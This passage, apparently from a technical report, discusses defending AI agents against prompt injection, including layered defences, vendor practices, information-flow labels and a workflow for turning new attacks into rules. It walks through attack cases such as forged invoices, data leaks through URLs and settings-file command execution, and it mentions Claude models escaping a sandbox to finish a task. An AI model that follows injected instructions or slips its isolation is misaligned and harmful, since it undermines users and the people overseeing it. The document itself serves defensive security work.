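We can test a principle against new attacks once someone has implemented it as a mechanism and left that mechanism unchanged. A few such tests have happened by accident. OpenAI's first patch for ShadowLeak failed against ZombieAgent, and Claude Code's list of harmless commands failed because it included `ping`. But Progent, which dates from 2025, resisted the attacks that Ma and colleagues' program generated in 2026.

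A deliberate test could work as follows:

1. The designers fix the code, the policies, the data labels and the lists of approved sites, and write down which outcomes the system should prevent.
2. Other people collect attacks that appear after that date and adapt them with full knowledge of the design.
3. The testers pair each attack with a legitimate request for the same action, as in the example of the landlord's new account. A good defence should block the first and allow the second.
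4. They count the harmful actions that actually take effect, the tasks completed and the number of times the system asks for approval.
5. They do the same for an undefended agent and for a filter that its developers stopped updating on the same date.

The filter matters because the main claim for principle-based defences is that they stay effective for longer. If the filter let through more and more attacks over the following year while the structural defence did not, this would support the claim. If both got worse at the same rate, the claim would be wrong, at least for that design.

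For the second step, Narisetty and colleagues suggest using attackers who optimise their wording to get past the monitor, forge the signs of a trusted source, persuade users to approve harmful actions, and look for side channels. Some attacks should also use only actions the policy permits. If these attacks succeed, the designers have still kept their promise, but the result shows how much harm it doesn't cover.

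Fixing the labels in advance may be the hardest condition to meet. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), which tests defences including CaMeL and Progent on attacks that tamper with the user's task, had to supply its own CaMeL policies and its own labels for which fields of each tool's output to trust. CaMeL then required details such as a payment's recipient and amount to come from trusted fields. In attack B, the labels would determine whether CaMeL allows a payment, for honest and false invoices alike. Testers who have already seen the attack can choose labels that make the defence look as secure as they like, so testers need to choose the labels before seeing the attack and report how many honest payments those labels block.

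## Combining the two approaches in deployed agents

Companies that offer agents to the public combine filters, trained models and hard limits, an approach called layered defence or defence in depth. The layers are meant to stop attacks that others miss, but a second layer adds little if it fails on the same attacks as the first.

### When layers multiply

Suppose a filter misses 10% of attacks and a separate check misses 5%. The share of attacks that get past both is

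P(both miss) = P(filter misses) × P(check misses, given that the filter missed)

If the failures are independent, the second factor is still 5%, and the result is 0.5%. But if every attack that beats the check also beats the filter, the second factor is 50%, the result is 5%, and the filter adds no protection.

Even a small overlap between the two layers' failures makes the combined defence much weaker. Suppose 1% of all attacks beat both layers for the same reason, and the failures are independent for the other 99%. Both layers then miss about 0.36% of attacks by coincidence, plus the shared 1%. The total of 1.36% is nearly three times what it would be if the layers failed independently, although each layer's own miss rate is unchanged.

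These rates are averages over a fixed mix of attacks, but a real attacker chooses which attacks to use. Someone who finds one message that beats both layers can keep sending it until a defender changes something. Finding that message may also take fewer attempts than multiplying the rates implies. Beating two independent layers at once would take an average of 200 random attempts, but an attacker who can test the layers separately needs about 10 for the filter and 20 for the check, and can then try to combine the results in one message. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites research in which attacks optimised separately against a model and its guard got past the two together.

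Layers of defence are most likely to fail together when they rely on the same information. A filter and a trained model both assess text, so a believable note about a new company policy may get past both. A limit on where the agent can send data depends on the destination, which persuasive wording does not change.

Layers also have to cover the same attack. Neither a filter nor a rule against mailing unapproved addresses stops invoice attack B, the ordinary invoice with a thief's account number, so using both does not reduce that risk.

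Adding layers of defence also adds errors. If one layer wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate tasks and another 3%, together they can block almost 5%. The extra code can also contain flaws. Anthropic received three reports of attacks on Claude Code that worked before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest, Claude Code ran commands from a downloaded project's settings file before asking whether the user trusted the project. Anthropic also found that widely used isolation software held up well, while the parts its own engineers built around it failed.

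### What developers and governments recommend

The main developers now plan for some injections to succeed. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Customers will sometimes deceive the worker, so the company also uses software to limit refunds. OpenAI says that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble such deception, and that filters between the agent and the outside world usually miss them because spotting one is as hard as spotting a lie. In one example, an email that looked like a routine follow-up about staff restructuring worked in 50% of tests.

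OpenAI looks for dangerous combinations of a source, which lets an outsider influence the agent, and a sink, which is an action that can do harm in the wrong context. A mechanism called Safe Url looks for web requests that would send information from the conversation to a third party. When it finds one, ChatGPT either blocks the request or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation.

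Google's framework, which Kern co-wrote, has three principles: agents must have well-defined human controllers, limited powers, and actions that people can observe. Willison's *An Introduction to Google’s Approach to AI Agent Security* (2025) describes the two layers that put these principles into practice. In the first, ordinary code checks each action against rules. It might block purchases above $500 and ask the user to confirm those between $100 and $500. An attacker could avoid both thresholds by making many purchases of $99, so such a rule also needs a limit on total spending. The second layer uses AI models to look for attacks, and Google acknowledges that this layer cannot give guarantees. Willison has trouble seeing why such a layer is worth adding. One reason to add it is that some harms, such as a misleading summary, involve no action for the first layer to check.

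Microsoft (2025) similarly distinguishes deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail, from probabilistic ones, which make success less likely. Its probabilistic defences include spotlighting and Prompt Shields, a classifier that Microsoft continually updates for new techniques. Its deterministic defences include access permissions and blocks on known ways of leaking data. Microsoft also leaves some actions to the user. For example, Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to send it. Microsoft's later guide, *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks*, lists ten layers of defence and warns that they add complexity, delay and false alarms.

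Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes training models to recognise injections, monitoring traffic and hiring outside testers. In it, Anthropic also asks customers to think carefully about which tools, data and permissions they give an agent. Anthropic's engineers advise limiting the agent's environment first and shaping the model's behaviour second.

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, takes much the same position. It advises against relying on detection alone and recommends limits that no text can override, though it adds that these limits may not strike the right balance between security and usefulness by themselves. For riskier uses, it discusses ruling out the lethal trifecta, citing the Agents Rule of Two. It leaves open how to grant permissions only when a task needs them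 without disrupting recurring tasks, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day.

Governments are more cautious. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. In a passage that TinyFish quotes, the agencies tell organisations to expect unexpected behaviour and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. According to the summary in *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance* (2026), organisations should never give agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use them only for low-risk tasks. Letting an assistant pay invoices would be hard to reconcile with that advice.

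The table separates the parts of each approach that don't depend on attack techniques from those that defenders have to keep updating.

| Source | Principles and fixed limits | Parts that need constant updating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No silent transfer of sensitive data to third parties | Safety training, and ways of recognising a transfer |
| Google | Human control, limited powers, observable actions, rules in code | Training on attacks, and models that look for them |
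| Anthropic | Isolation, limited network access, passwords kept out of reach | Training, traffic monitoring, outside testing |
| Microsoft | Access permissions, blocked leak routes, user consent | Prompt Shields, and monitoring for changes of plan |
| Frontier Model Forum | Restricted scope, and limits outside the model | Classifiers and adversarial testing |
| The six government agencies | No broad access, and a preference for reversible actions | Judgements about which tasks are low-risk |

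The division isn't perfect. "No silent transfer" is a stable principle, but OpenAI had to change its link rules after ZombieAgent showed that the order of web visits could carry data.

### Separation and labels in real products

No mainstream agent appears to fully separate its planner from untrusted text by default. McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written for the security firm Sophos in spring 2026, says that none of Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub's Copilot agent and Gemini CLI had yet adopted CaMeL or the dual-model pattern.

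Google's Chrome browser has adopted part of the idea. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explains that the model planning the agent's actions still reads web pages, so an injection can influence it. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, sees a description of each proposed action but not the unfiltered page, and can reject actions that don't serve the user's goal. Unlike CaMeL, Chrome lets the model that reads outside text choose actions, and the isolated model can only veto them.

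The critic would probably stop attack A, since forwarding the mailbox doesn't help pay an invoice. In attack B the payment would match the user's request, so the user would have to catch the attack. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, says that Chrome requires human approval before any high-stakes action. Parker's earlier wording, that the agent "will try to pause", is more careful because Chrome relies partly on models to recognise such actions.

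Chrome also restricts which sites the agent can use during a task. The full design has one set of sites the agent may only read and another where it may also click and type. The first release had only the second set. A component that does not see untrusted pages decides which sites are relevant, and ordinary code limits the URLs the model writes to known public ones.

Label tracking has gone further, mostly as an experimental option. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. In its example, an agent reads public bug reports and can post replies. If a report tricks the agent into reading a file of passwords, the file's "private" label blocks the public reply. The developer has to switch FIDES on and label the data sources, and so far it works only in Python.

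At launch, Agent Framework treated data from unlabelled tools as trusted, the flaw that Narisetty and colleagues criticised. Microsoft's documentation now gives "untrusted" as the default. But the framework also treats unlabelled tool results as public, so the agent could still leak private data if a developer forgets to label its source.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a similar experiment in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line. Users have to turn it on, and it covers only some tools. GitHub's server can now label content from public repositories (shared project folders) as untrusted and content from private ones as trusted.

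GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs agents on software projects, uses labels to decide what an agent may read. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* calls the filtering of suspicious wording "a cat-and-mouse game". The system instead ranks each item by who wrote it and whether a maintainer, someone in charge of the project, has approved it. With the minimum level set to "approved", the agent sees a stranger's comment only if a maintainer endorses it. A small reference monitor compares the labels but does not interpret them, so GitHub can add data sources without changing the monitor.

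Maintainers can set the system to count a thumbs-up as an endorsement. This is convenient, but someone who gives a thumbs-up just to thank a contributor could let an attack through. The system also records where private data goes but does not yet stop leaks between projects.

### Are robust models enough?

One objection to structural controls is that models are becoming robust enough not to need them, while the controls prevent too much useful work. Anthropic reports that single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a Gray Swan benchmark, and that the success rate rose to 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. CaMeL, a structural control, stopped every attack in AgentDyn but completed none of the tasks.

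*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that robust models greatly reduce successful attacks, but gives two reasons not to rely on them alone. Ordinary language is ambiguous, so the model has to infer what the user authorised. The model's behaviour can also vary between runs or change when an attacker alters the input. A monitor avoids this inconsistency, but it avoids the ambiguity only if someone has turned the user's wishes into a correct policy, which remains difficult for open-ended tasks.

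OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a person, but says that using one will not always be feasible or affordable. The proof by Fei and colleagues implies that even such a model could not tell a perfectly forged invoice from a genuine one by its text alone.

The objection that controls make agents less useful is strong against controls that constrain the whole task, such as a plan fixed in advance, but much weaker against a narrow rule on a single tool. An agent whose payments are checked against a supplier list of account numbers can still read, make plans and revise them, and the user is interrupted only when a number is new. When broad controls limit an agent too much, the sensible response is to use narrower rules where the damage could be serious and rely more on the model elsewhere.

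### Will capable models find the gaps?

A second objection is that a sufficiently capable agent will find a weakness in whatever confines it. Anthropic says its newer models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, and that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task. An attacker who hijacks such an agent gains this ability.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that known escapes result from poor implementation of the principles. In one recent incident, agents got around their isolation through a shared service that could reach the internet on their behalf. A monitor that doesn't cover such a service doesn't provide complete mediation, and its designers can fix that.

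This reply shows that people can repair a gap after finding it, but not that they will find it before a capable agent does. Explicit policies do make the search easier, because people can read them and use software to compare them with a specification. Removing a permission also never allows something the policy previously blocked, provided the rest of the system stays the same and works correctly. Retraining a model, by contrast, may fix one behaviour and weaken another.

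The objection therefore supports giving agents less access. An agent that can't access the bank has far fewer ways to misuse it than one whose payments all go through a complicated check. The objection gives little support for relying on filters instead, because a capable attacker can search for gaps in those too.

### Which harms need a hard rule

A hard rule is most useful when the harm would be serious, hard to reverse and visible in an action that code can check. Detection can take the lead when mistakes are cheap to correct, or when no clear rule exists. For the invoice assistant and similar agents, this suggests the following division:

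| Harm | Hard rule | Role of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to a thief | Pay accounts on file and ask about others | Flag unusual amounts |
| Private data sent to a stranger | Limit recipients and network destinations | Look for secrets in permitted traffic |
| Damage to important software | Require another person's approval | Help the reviewer find suspicious changes |
| An agent expanding its own powers | Keep permissions and approved lists out of its reach | Report attempts to change them |
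| A misleading summary | None that code can reliably check | Main defence, along with a link to the original |
| Mail sorted into the wrong folder | Not needed if the user can move it back | Main defence |

GitHub applies a rule of the third kind to its Copilot cloud agent. The agent can propose changes to a program but cannot approve them or add them to the main version. The user who requested a change cannot approve it either. This rule follows the 1975 principle of separation of privilege, and it holds however an attacker persuaded the agent to write the change.

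McKerchar recommends starting with an organisation's three to five most sensitive connections, such as payments and the system that manages accounts. The agent would choose from a fixed set of operations and fill in the details, while a separate program held the password and made the request. The agent would lose the freedom to use those connections in new ways. To defend against attack B, the program would still have to check the account number, because a thief does not need the password if the agent can request any payment.

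Operators can reduce disruption by recording what a rule would block before they enforce it. Microsoft's Agent Framework has a trial mode that does this. It shows how often the rule would interfere with normal work, but leaves the agent unprotected during the trial, so it is a poor choice for a payment tool already in use.

Some harms are hard to prevent with either kind of defence. An attacker who influences an email that the agent is allowed to send may insert a false statement, and neither a recipient list nor a filter for injected commands is likely to stop it. To limit the damage, a company can apply the agencies' emphasis on reversibility by holding important messages for review, keeping the originals and making sure that someone can correct mistakes.

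### From a new attack to a better rule

A new technique should lead to a quick patch and then to a check of the rule that ought to have prevented the harm. Microsoft gives an example. After Johann Rehberger reported that an injection could leak data through the address of an image, Microsoft blocked that route. It then looked for variants and also blocked certain untrusted links. A defender could organise the work like this:

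1. **Patch.** Block the reported attack and add it to the filter's examples and the model's training data. An attacker trainer such as GPT-Red can produce variations.
2. **Describe the harm without the technique.** "A fake system message fooled the agent" describes a technique. "Private data reached an unapproved site" describes an outcome that a rule can address.
3. **Find out why no rule stopped it.** The action may have bypassed the monitor, an approved action may have allowed more than its name suggested, a label may have been wrong, or nobody may have written a rule for that outcome.
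4. **Repair the rule and look for other routes.** After ShadowLeak, this would have meant asking how else a web visit could carry data, as well as stopping the agent from altering addresses.
5. **Test the rule without the filter.** Assume that the attacker controls the model and try to cause the same harm. Then run legitimate requests for similar actions to see what the repair costs.

The third step may show that every rule worked as intended. If a known supplier's invoice is for too much money and the assistant pays it, the account check still worked correctly. The company then has to decide whether to limit the amount, have a person compare the invoice with the order, or accept the risk.

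If the new technique fools the model but the monitor blocks the harmful action, updating the filter is still necessary but less urgent. Defenders can first address techniques that lead to actions their rules allow.
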